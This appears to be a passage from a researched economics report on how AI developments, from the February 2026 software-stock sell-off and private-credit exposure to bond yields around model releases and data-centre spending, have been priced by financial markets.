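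The January 2025 model release was also unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases from five developers and found that, in the days around a release, shares with high exposure to AI on average outperformed those with low exposure.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. One reviews contracts, tracks regulatory compliance and sorts confidentiality agreements (Goodman, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*). Others automate tasks in sales, marketing and data analysis. On Tuesday 3 February, shares in companies that sell such services fell steeply (Reuters, *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026).

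| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database and news | Nearly 18% during the day |
| RELX | Legal and scientific data | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional data | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

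The S&P 500 lost only 0.84% that day, so this was a repricing of particular businesses. A subscription business is worth a lot because investors expect customers to keep paying for many years. If there is a small yearly chance h that AI replaces the product and the payments stop, the formula for the price becomes roughly

P = D / (r − g + h)

With a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, a 1% yearly chance of replacement lowers the price from 33.3 to 25. Investors who had ignored this risk and then put it at 1% would have cut their valuations by a quarter, even if next year's profits looked safe.

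The plug-ins were only part of the cause. Thomson Reuters shares had already lost about 22% in 2025, and RELX shares had almost halved from their February 2025 peak. bbc.bm (2026) reported that SAP, Europe's largest software company, had lost around $40 billion of market value a week earlier after a disappointing cloud forecast. Some analysts thought the reaction was excessive. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush, quoted by S&P Global, argued that many customers would not risk their data by moving to new AI systems soon.

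### A fictional crash in 2028

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% by then and unemployment has reached 10.2% (Lichtenberg 2026, in Fortune). The crisis happens because AI works well. The newsletter Frontera describes a loop in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with shrinking profit margins then invest in more AI to cut costs further.

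On the Monday, the Dow Jones index dropped 821 points. The investment firm KKR lost 9% and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6%, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. That afternoon, DePorre's *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (2026) called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay may have been a partial cause.

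Citrini and Shah had no new facts about any company and said they were not making a prediction. A scenario can still change a reasonable investor's valuation if it draws attention to a neglected risk. An investor who raises their estimate of the probability of a 38% fall by three percentage points should value the market about 1% lower. But the scenario may not have caused the day's fall, because investors were already nervous and commentators usually choose an explanation after seeing prices drop.

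In an event study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compared the returns of 31 companies' shares from 23 to 25 February with the returns expected from each share's usual relationship to the market. The difference, called the abnormal return, was close to zero on average for suppliers of older computer systems and worse for financial companies that rely heavily on such systems. Trading in the suppliers' shares was about double its normal level, but it also doubled in the control group. With so few companies, the averages can also hide large individual moves.

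Citrini's loop is weakest in its account of where the saved wages go. If a company cuts its wage bill by 100, its owners gain 100 in profit or its customers gain through lower prices. Total spending falls only if they spend less of that money than the workers would have. A government or central bank could also support demand. A crash like the one in the essay therefore requires both a large shift of income towards people who save it and a weak policy response. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

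### The lenders behind software companies

Private credit funds had lent heavily to software companies, which had steady subscription revenue, high margins and little need for equipment. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that these loans grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025. They made up 19% of all direct loans. Private credit also finances data centres, so some funds have lent both to AI's suppliers and to companies that AI might replace.

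Most of these funds disclose little, but business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized companies, must report their loans one by one. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026), in *AI disruption in private credit*, counted about $115 billion of software loans at BDCs, around a fifth of their lending. Octus, a credit research firm, put the share of software at about 32% of BDC investments in March 2026, probably because it defined the sector more broadly.

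Between October 2025 and February 2026, software shares fell by almost 30% and BDC shares by about 10%. Lenders lose less because the owners' stake absorbs losses first, but that stake is small in a heavily indebted company. MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026) found that, among companies borrowing from private credit funds, software companies had more debt and depended more on future growth than the others.

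The February fall was also specific to software. MSCI attributes the drop in BDC shares in the first week of the month to a 6% repricing of software borrowers' risk. According to the BIS, BDCs with many software loans did about five percentage points worse than the rest between October and early March. Avalos and colleagues, however, reported in July that investors valued BDCs with high and low software exposure similarly. But they sorted the BDCs by their 2020 loans and used loan data that end in 2025, before the sell-off.

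The loans showed little damage at first. Avalos and colleagues found that less than 1% of software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for other BDC loans. Late payments are a lagging measure, because a company loses customers well before it misses a payment. Some borrowers can also avoid missing payments by paying interest "in kind", which means adding it to the debt. Octus found that software borrowers used this option less in early 2026, which is reassuring, but it also found that the share of loans priced below 90% of face value had risen to 8.4%.

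Losses would spread across many lenders, with the largest falling on a few. About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015. The five largest BDCs hold around 37% of the loans. BDCs have low leverage, so Avalos and colleagues worry more about other private credit funds, which disclose less and have links to banks that are harder to trace.

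### Withdrawals and the limits on them

Investors in a BDC listed on an exchange leave by selling their shares to someone else, so the fund keeps its money. Unlisted BDCs, which hold about a quarter of BDC software loans, buy back shares every quarter at a price based on their own estimate of the loans' value. They usually limit each quarter's purchases to 5% of the fund.

The withdrawal limit protects the investors who stay. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and values them at 100 each, but its loans are worth only 90 per share. If half the investors leave at 100, the fund pays out 5,000 of its 9,000, and each remaining share is worth 80. If only 5% can leave, each remaining share is worth about 89.5. Those who leave still gain at the others' expense, but much less. Investors can make this gain every quarter until the fund lowers its valuation, so the limit slows a run but doesn't remove the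 reason for it.

The percentages below show how much of each fund investors asked to withdraw in 2026. The figures for individual funds come from KSL's *Private credit roundup*, and the total from *KKR's K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026).

| Fund | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 38.1% | 39.0% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| Goldman Sachs' GS Credit | 3.2% | 2.0% |
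| 19 unlisted BDCs together | 12.7% | 11.5% |

In the second quarter, investors asked to redeem 10% of the shares in Blackstone's $79 billion flagship private credit fund, but the fund allowed only 5% (Kilgour, 2026, *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?*). In the third quarter, investors in the 19 funds asked to withdraw $13.8 billion and received about 40% of it.

These requests overstate new demand to leave. With a limit of 5%, investors who ask to redeem 39% of a fund get about an eighth of what they request. Some may therefore ask for more than they need, and many ask again the next quarter. Blue Owl attributed most of the third-quarter requests at its Credit Income fund to repeat requests. Even so, if the 39% all want to leave and nobody else does, the fund would need more than two years to buy them out at 5% of the remaining shares each quarter.

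The high figure at Blue Owl's technology fund suggests that worries about software contributed to the withdrawal requests. But requests were also above average at Blue Owl's broader fund, so some investors may have distrusted the manager. A 5% limit on withdrawals also doesn't guarantee that a fund can pay 5%. Avalos and colleagues warn that cash and loan repayments usually cannot cover withdrawals of that size quarter after quarter, and a fund that runs short must borrow or sell loans.

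### Software, chips and loans by late 2026

The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26% between late January and its low in April. It needed a gain of about 35% to return to its late-January level, and by 6 October it was up 5% for the year. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, attributes the rebound to strong earnings and partnerships with AI developers. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%.

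Many of the companies investors had worried about did not share in the recovery. According to *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, the software index was again slightly down for the year by late November, after a general fall in technology shares. The security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were up 89% and 72%, because AI-driven hacking had increased demand for their products. Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30%, and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, was down 58%. Investors had sold the whole sector in February, but by November they were distinguishing companies with their own data and loyal customers from the rest.

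Good earnings in 2026 do not prove that the February prices were too low. A company with a 1% chance each year of losing its business to AI will most likely report normal profits for many years.

The two episodes also show that whether AI succeeds does not by itself determine which shares fall. Technical progress hurt chip makers in January 2025, when it seemed to reduce the computing power each task needs, and software companies in February 2026, when it seemed to make their products replaceable. Disappointing progress would also hurt chip makers, but it could help software companies by removing the threat. Holding both is therefore safer than holding either alone over long periods, but not necessarily on a given day. On 3 February, for example, Nvidia fell by 2.8% along with the software companies. By early October the Philadelphia semiconductor index had gained 87.5% for the year, far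 more than software shares, and in November chip shares fell much more.

The main test for lenders will come when software companies have to refinance. At one Blue Owl technology fund, software loans no longer expected to be paid in full made up only 0.6% of the portfolio at cost. But 35% of the software debt that Octus tracks falls due in 2028 and 2029, and most borrowers will need new loans to repay the old ones. Blue Owl's managers expect stronger companies to get extensions on stricter terms, while weaker ones may have to cut their debt sharply or hand the business to their lenders. By then lenders may know more about the threat from AI. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, quoted by Jose, expects the real test for software companies in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a stronger competitor.

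## Government bond yields around AI model releases

Long-term government bond yields show more directly than share prices how investors value money in the distant future, because a bond's payments are known in advance. A share's price can change because investors revise their profit forecasts or the return they require, and the price change alone does not show which. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the government repays it, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises.

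The American government sells ordinary bonds, called Treasuries, and bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, called TIPS. The yield on TIPS is close to the real interest rate.

### Why both riches and extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up long-term real interest rates, whether they expected it to raise economic growth above 30% a year or to end humanity. They first published the argument in January 2023 and last revised it in June 2026.

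People save partly to move spending from years of plenty to leaner years. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people think this way, fewer of them are willing to lend, and borrowers have to offer more interest. A standard formula covers both cases:

r ≈ δ + h + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later, and h is the yearly risk of extinction. Yearly consumption growth has mean μ and variance σ². Growth is measured in logarithms, which is close to percentage growth when changes are small. The parameter γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, someone whose consumption rises by 10% values an extra dollar about 10% less.

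The formula comes from the choice of a lender who gives up one dollar today for 1 + r dollars in a year. Impatience and the risk of extinction multiply the value of the repayment by e^−(δ+h). If log consumption grows by x, the lender values each repaid dollar e^−γx times as much as a dollar today. The loan is just worth making when

1 = (1 + r) × e^−(δ+h) × E[e^−γx]

where E stands for the average over all possible values of x. If x follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², that average is e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms gives the formula, because ln(1 + r) is close to r.

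The table shows the results when impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and the variance is ignored.

| Expected growth (μ) | Yearly extinction risk (h) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% |
| 30% | 0% | 31% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% |

Such changes would cause large losses for owners of long-term bonds. An inflation-protected promise to pay $1 in 30 years is worth 41 cents at a real interest rate of 3% and 4 cents at 11%. If the rate rose from 3% to 11%, the owner would lose about nine tenths of the bond's value, even if the government never missed a payment.

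The variance term instead lowers r, because people who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution. The effect is tiny in normal times, at 0.02 percentage points when γ is 1 and the standard deviation (σ) is two points. When γ is 2 and σ is ten points, however, the effect is two points. News that made growth both faster and much less certain could therefore lower interest rates.

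Other exceptions depend on what people would do with their wealth. If AI creates new products that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could remain valuable even to the rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". People might also care only about having more than their neighbours, in which case growth that enriched everyone would give them no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept that faster growth would not raise rates under either assumption, though extinction risk still would. Fear of a catastrophe that people survive, by contrast, lowers yields, because survivors would be poor and would value a safe bond highly.

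The data show a loose link between expected growth and real interest rates. Using professional forecasts from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise rates by about four points, half the increase in the table. Changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates. The evidence on extinction risk is indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

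### What the level of interest rates reveals

In their original post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the later paper, they used past correlations to make a rough estimate of growth from ten-year real rates, which at the end of 2022 were 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. They estimated average growth of 2.6% and 0.7% a year over the following decade, far below 30%, but admitted that this took a simple correlation "far too seriously".

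The joint-hypothesis problem applies here too, since a low rate may mean that the formula leaves something out. Long-term yields are also a poor guide to outcomes that investors think possible but unlikely. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a bond's payment in 30 years will be almost worthless to them because they will be dead or immensely rich. They would pay about 10% less for the bond today, which would raise a 3% yield by only about 0.4 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.4 points. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect transformative AI, but only weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

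Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. With the values of δ and γ used above, that rate implies growth of 1.75%. Halperin thought the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation, though borrowing by AI companies was probably adding to it. He still saw no sign that investors confidently expected explosive growth, but said a milder acceleration to 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates.

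A yield near 5% on ordinary Treasuries in late 2026 would not by itself show that investors expect transformative AI. If they expected inflation of 2.25%, the real rate would be only 2.75%. Central bank policy also affects yields, and investors could not easily predict it. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh voted to leave rates unchanged while inflation was far above the Fed's 2% target. He expected AI to lower prices eventually.

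Public debt also affects yields. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, reports that Treasuries fall in price on bad news about the government's finances and that investors now pay a smaller premium for their safety. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, estimates that changes in the supply of savings and the demand for capital lowered real rates in advanced economies by about five percentage points over half a century. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would raise them by about the same amount.

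### Falling yields around 30 releases

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by studying how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four developers because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

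Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. In the 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi had found that Treasury, TIPS and corporate bond yields fell.

The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders saw models early; METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But the decline could also have begun early because something other than AI moved the market.

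Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so these periods often overlap. The average day in the sample fell within more than two of them. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate the typical yield change on each day of the period, assuming that the effects of overlapping releases add up. They then summed the daily changes.

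With so few releases, an unrelated event such as an inflation report could produce a pattern by chance. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to judge how likely this was. In one, a permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. If few of the random sets produce changes as large as the real dates do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

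The permutation test assumes that releases do not influence one another's timing, which is doubtful if developers rush out models in response to competitors' releases. For the time-shift test, the researchers kept the real release dates and moved the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves any clustering of releases but requires enough yield data after each one, so they dropped all releases after 7 July 2025.

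They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They classed a release as good news about the speed of progress if, over the 15 trading days either side of it, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and as bad news if the forecast moved later. The table gives p-values, the probability of changes at least this large if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers examined a dozen bond series, one of which might have moved by chance.

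| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time shift, 15 days either side | Time shift, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the three weeks on either side of a release, especially after good news. It is weaker for the full six weeks, so it is less certain that yields stayed low than that they fell.

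A significant result for one group but not for another does not prove that the groups differ. A further test addresses this by ranking all 30 releases. Yields tended to fall more after releases that moved the Metaculus date further forward. This relationship is strong over 15 days (p = 0.003) but disappears over 30 days.

The banking crisis of March 2023 could explain part of the decline in yields. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March and investors rushed to buy safe bonds, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1. The results change little when Andrews and Farboodi leave out that release date or any other single date. When they leave out certain combinations of two or three dates, yields still fall, but the decline is no longer statistically significant. Yields also fall after good news in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and at long maturities the decline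 remains significant when they account for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

Oddly, yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news, possibly because the bad news was not very bad. The Metaculus question sets a specific threshold that includes robotic skills, so a model can fall short on that measure and still impress investors. On a second question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "good" releases and 0.5 points around the "bad" ones. But nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was soon above 95% and could hardly rise further.

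### What the fall would mean for growth or extinction risk

The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict. To measure the implied change in beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for a future period. They looked at TIPS rates for the years from 10 to 20 years ahead, when AI might have changed the economy's growth rate. On average, a release lowered these rates by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. If impatience and uncertainty are unchanged, the interest-rate formula gives

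Δh + γΔμ = −0.098

where Δ means a change. If the extinction risk h did not change either, and γ is 2, expected growth must have fallen by 0.098/2, or 0.049 percentage points a year. If expected growth did not change, the yearly risk must have fallen by the full 0.098 points. Many combinations also fit, such as a fall of 0.04 points in the risk and 0.029 points in expected growth.

In this model, the risk includes any event after which bond payments no longer matter to people, such as extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs the money. A lower h can therefore mean that investors think extinction is less likely, that they think such abundance is less likely, or both.

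Greater uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall in yields. If investors became less sure about the permanent growth rate, the effect would accumulate over time, and forward rates would fall more at longer horizons. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern. A lower risk of an extreme event cannot be the whole explanation either. Such an event would make both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS worthless, so a lower probability of it should raise both prices by the same proportion. Prices of long-term Treasuries rose more than those of TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation in the long run, although the difference is only marginally significant.

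Summed over 30 releases, the estimates imply that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 1.47 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly risk by 2.93 points. An investor who first expected 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid technical progress had this effect, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves looked for other explanations.

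### Shareholders who gain and workers who save

The formula uses one growth rate for everybody, but a bond's price depends on the consumption growth its buyers expect. Suppose AI raises average consumption by 10% a year while workers, who own few shares, expect their own consumption to fall by 1% a year. If workers are the main buyers of safe bonds, impatience is 1% and γ is 1, then the real interest rate is 1% − 1% = 0%, even though the economy is growing quickly.

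In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate drops to almost zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Blockworks explains that workers who depend on wages and cannot invest in risky assets save heavily to protect their future spending, and put the money in safe bonds.

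An earlier paper by Maresca reached almost the opposite result. In that paper, people who expect AI to replace labour race to buy a share of its future income, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Maresca regards the two papers as the ends of the possible range. Knowing that AI will replace workers is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of interest rates, which also depends on whether those workers can buy the assets that profit from AI.

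Another economist, Ricardo Caballero, argues that AI lowers interest rates by enriching wealthy people, who save much of any gain. His explanation does not require anyone to expect a poorer future.

If good AI news made shareholders richer, share prices should have risen when yields fell. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the releases. This is evidence against Caballero's explanation, but not decisive evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no daily share price, and the 2026 study of 29 releases mentioned earlier found that shares with high exposure to AI did beat the others. The workers' version could hold without a rise in the whole market. Testing it would require data on who bought bonds around the releases, which yields do not provide.

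### Safer public debt

Investors might also buy Treasuries because faster growth would make the government better able to repay its debt. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, starts from the Congressional Budget Office's budget rules of thumb. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue more than spending, because tax revenue rises with incomes, while much spending depends on the number of pensioners or on yearly decisions by Congress.

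By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of its market value. With an extra half point a year, debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. Good AI news could therefore lower yields even though investors expect more growth. The direction of this effect is easier to defend than its size, because the post gives two different figures, 70 and 101 basis points, for the fall in yields from the same 0.1 points of growth.

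The argument also depends on what Congress does with the money. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. The Treasury is expected to run a combined deficit of $12.5 trillion in present value over the next 30 years, so the whole value of the debt depends on what investors assume about the years after 2055.

Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if AI news made US government debt safer. The gap between corporate bond and Treasury yields should also widen after good AI news if the government gains more than companies do, but they found that it did not.

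Default insurance does not protect bondholders against inflation, which a government that borrows in its own currency can allow to reduce the real value of its debt. But if less fear of inflation explained the fall in yields, those on ordinary Treasuries should have fallen while those on TIPS changed little, and both fell. Expected inflation, measured by the gap between the two yields, also fell more consistently after bad AI news than after good news. Improved public finances may have contributed to the fall in yields, but the evidence does not favour them as the main cause.

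### The opposite reaction to open-weight models

All the main models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample were closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, which anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1. Its sample covers 47 releases, 24 closed and 23 open, from late 2022 to August 2025. The table shows the change in 30-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after.

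| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | −13 to −18 basis points | +11 to +15 basis points | 27 to 30 basis points |
| TIPS | −7 to −10 basis points | +7 to +9 basis points | 15 to 18 basis points |

Together, the releases had almost no effect on bond yields. This removes much of the puzzle about the total, since investors need not have lowered their growth forecasts by more than a percentage point if open releases raised them again. But it doesn't explain why open and closed releases would have different effects when the technology in the models is similar.

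The difference between the two groups is better established than the rise after open releases, which in some tests is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. Björkegren found that neither the models' quality nor their distance from the best model of the day explained the difference, and that Chinese and other open models had similar effects. The direction of the Metaculus forecast had no consistent effect, contrary to Andrews and Farboodi's result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell after good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

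Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who profits. A closed model may concentrate gains in a few companies, whose owners save much of what they earn. An open model lets many businesses build their own AI systems, and they may borrow to do so, which raises interest rates. Investors might also expect open models to spread income more widely or to be more dangerous, and either expectation raises rates in the formula.

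These results fit Maresca's and Caballero's accounts better than the one based on public finances. If AI lowers yields because it raises productivity and tax revenue, a good open model should lower them too. But this inference relies on 47 releases whose effects overlap heavily, and conditions unrelated to AI may have differed between the open and closed releases.

### Pressures that build up between releases

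The bond manager PIMCO examined 43 release days since January 2023, using the real interest rate that investors expected for a five-year period starting five years later. This rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on release days but rose by about 100 over the whole period, so it must have risen by about 200 on all other days combined. PIMCO estimates that around half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up money for a long time. A lower premium would fit both a greater desire for safe assets and more confidence in public finances. PIMCO concludes that AI may be good for bonds, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells bond funds.

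AI may also have contributed to the rise in yields on other days, through heavy borrowing to build data centres. Halperin mentions one Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Such borrowing would push yields up gradually as construction grows over months and years, so a study of release dates cannot detect its effect. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter infer from AI companies' investment, rather than from bond yields, that these companies expect very fast growth.

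An event study also measures only the response to surprises. If investors expected a strong model and got a slightly weaker one, yields would move on the disappointment even though AI had improved. Each release also gives only one change in yields, which could reflect changes in expected growth, extinction risk, the distribution of income and the safety of the debt. No statistical method can separate these four effects from that change alone. Growth forecasts from the same investors, or records of who bought the bonds, would narrow the range of possible explanations.

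Until then, a long-term bond could either gain or lose value as AI improves. If yields fall because workers fear for their wages, the bond gains value and offers those workers some protection. If investors come to expect the growth that Chow and colleagues describe, the bond could lose most of its value, while higher interest rates would also push down share prices.

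## The data-centre build-out: what the spending implies and what a bust would leave

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the spending on AI data centres. Their capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, was $155 billion in 2022 and should reach about $755 billion in 2026. Economists have used these figures to infer what the companies expect from AI, and asked how much of the investment would survive a fall in share prices.

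### Spending by company

The yearly figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Wachter and Wachter (2026), *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The last column comes from company results that they collected.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 44 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 36 |
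| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 31 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 20 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 19 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 149 |

Microsoft publishes no yearly forecast, so its 2026 figure is an estimate based on its quarterly results and analysts' reports. Oracle's quarter runs from December to February.

In the first quarter of 2026, the five companies spent almost as much as in the whole of 2022. To reach the forecast, they would have to spend about $200 billion in each remaining quarter, which is possible because they usually spend the most late in the year. In April, Meta raised its forecast range for the year by $10 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive, so part of the growth in spending buys no extra computing power.

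The five companies' spending was equal to 1.2% of American GDP in 2025 and should reach 2.4% in 2026. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough, because the companies also build outside the United States and buy much of their equipment abroad. According to PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale*, American imports of servers and chips have risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data-centre buildings has risen by only about $16 billion. If the companies cut their spending, much of the loss would therefore fall on foreign manufacturers rather than on American GDP, which does not include imports.

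### The productivity jump that would justify the spending

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72, assume that the companies invest only if they expect an adequate return. They calculate how much more productive AI equipment must become for the spending to be worthwhile.

They first estimate how much capital the companies had before the boom. If equipment loses 25% of its value each year and the companies spent $155 billion a year just to replace it, they must have owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor m, the companies replace a year's wear, buy the missing capital at once, and then replace wear on the larger stock for three more years. With starting capital K, their total investment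 I over the four years is

I = 0.25K + (m − 1)K + 3 × 0.25mK

Wachter and Wachter put investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. This includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which is their own estimate because no company has published a forecast for that year. Solving for m gives

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The spending therefore makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level. The gain for the whole economy would be much smaller, because the sector produced only about 3% of American output before the boom.

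The result depends on several assumptions. If 2027 spending only matches 2026 spending, m falls to 2.4. If equipment loses 15% of its value a year, m is 2.2. The timing of investment matters more. The model puts about half of the investment in the first year, but actual spending started much lower and has risen every year, so less of the equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027. Adding each year's spending to the starting $620 billion and subtracting 25% for wear gives capital of about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting amount. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for calculations of this kind.

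Cheaper funding could also encourage investment but could explain only a small part of this increase. In the model, cutting the required return from 15% to 10% would raise desired capital by 22%.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter assume that, after the first jump in productivity, there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, so the probabilities in the table are assumptions, not estimates. The interest rates and equity premiums are for investors with moderate risk aversion (γ = 3).

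| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP | Safe real interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | – | – | 3.1% | – | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | 4.18% | 1.00% |

The GDP figures follow almost directly from the size of the sector. If a sector that produces 3.1% of output grows to 2.7 times its size, it adds 1.7 × 3.1%, or about 5%, to GDP. After three such jumps, it is almost 20 times as large and adds nearly 60%. The model leaves out any benefit to other sectors from cheaper AI. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions because the others depend on speculative further jumps.

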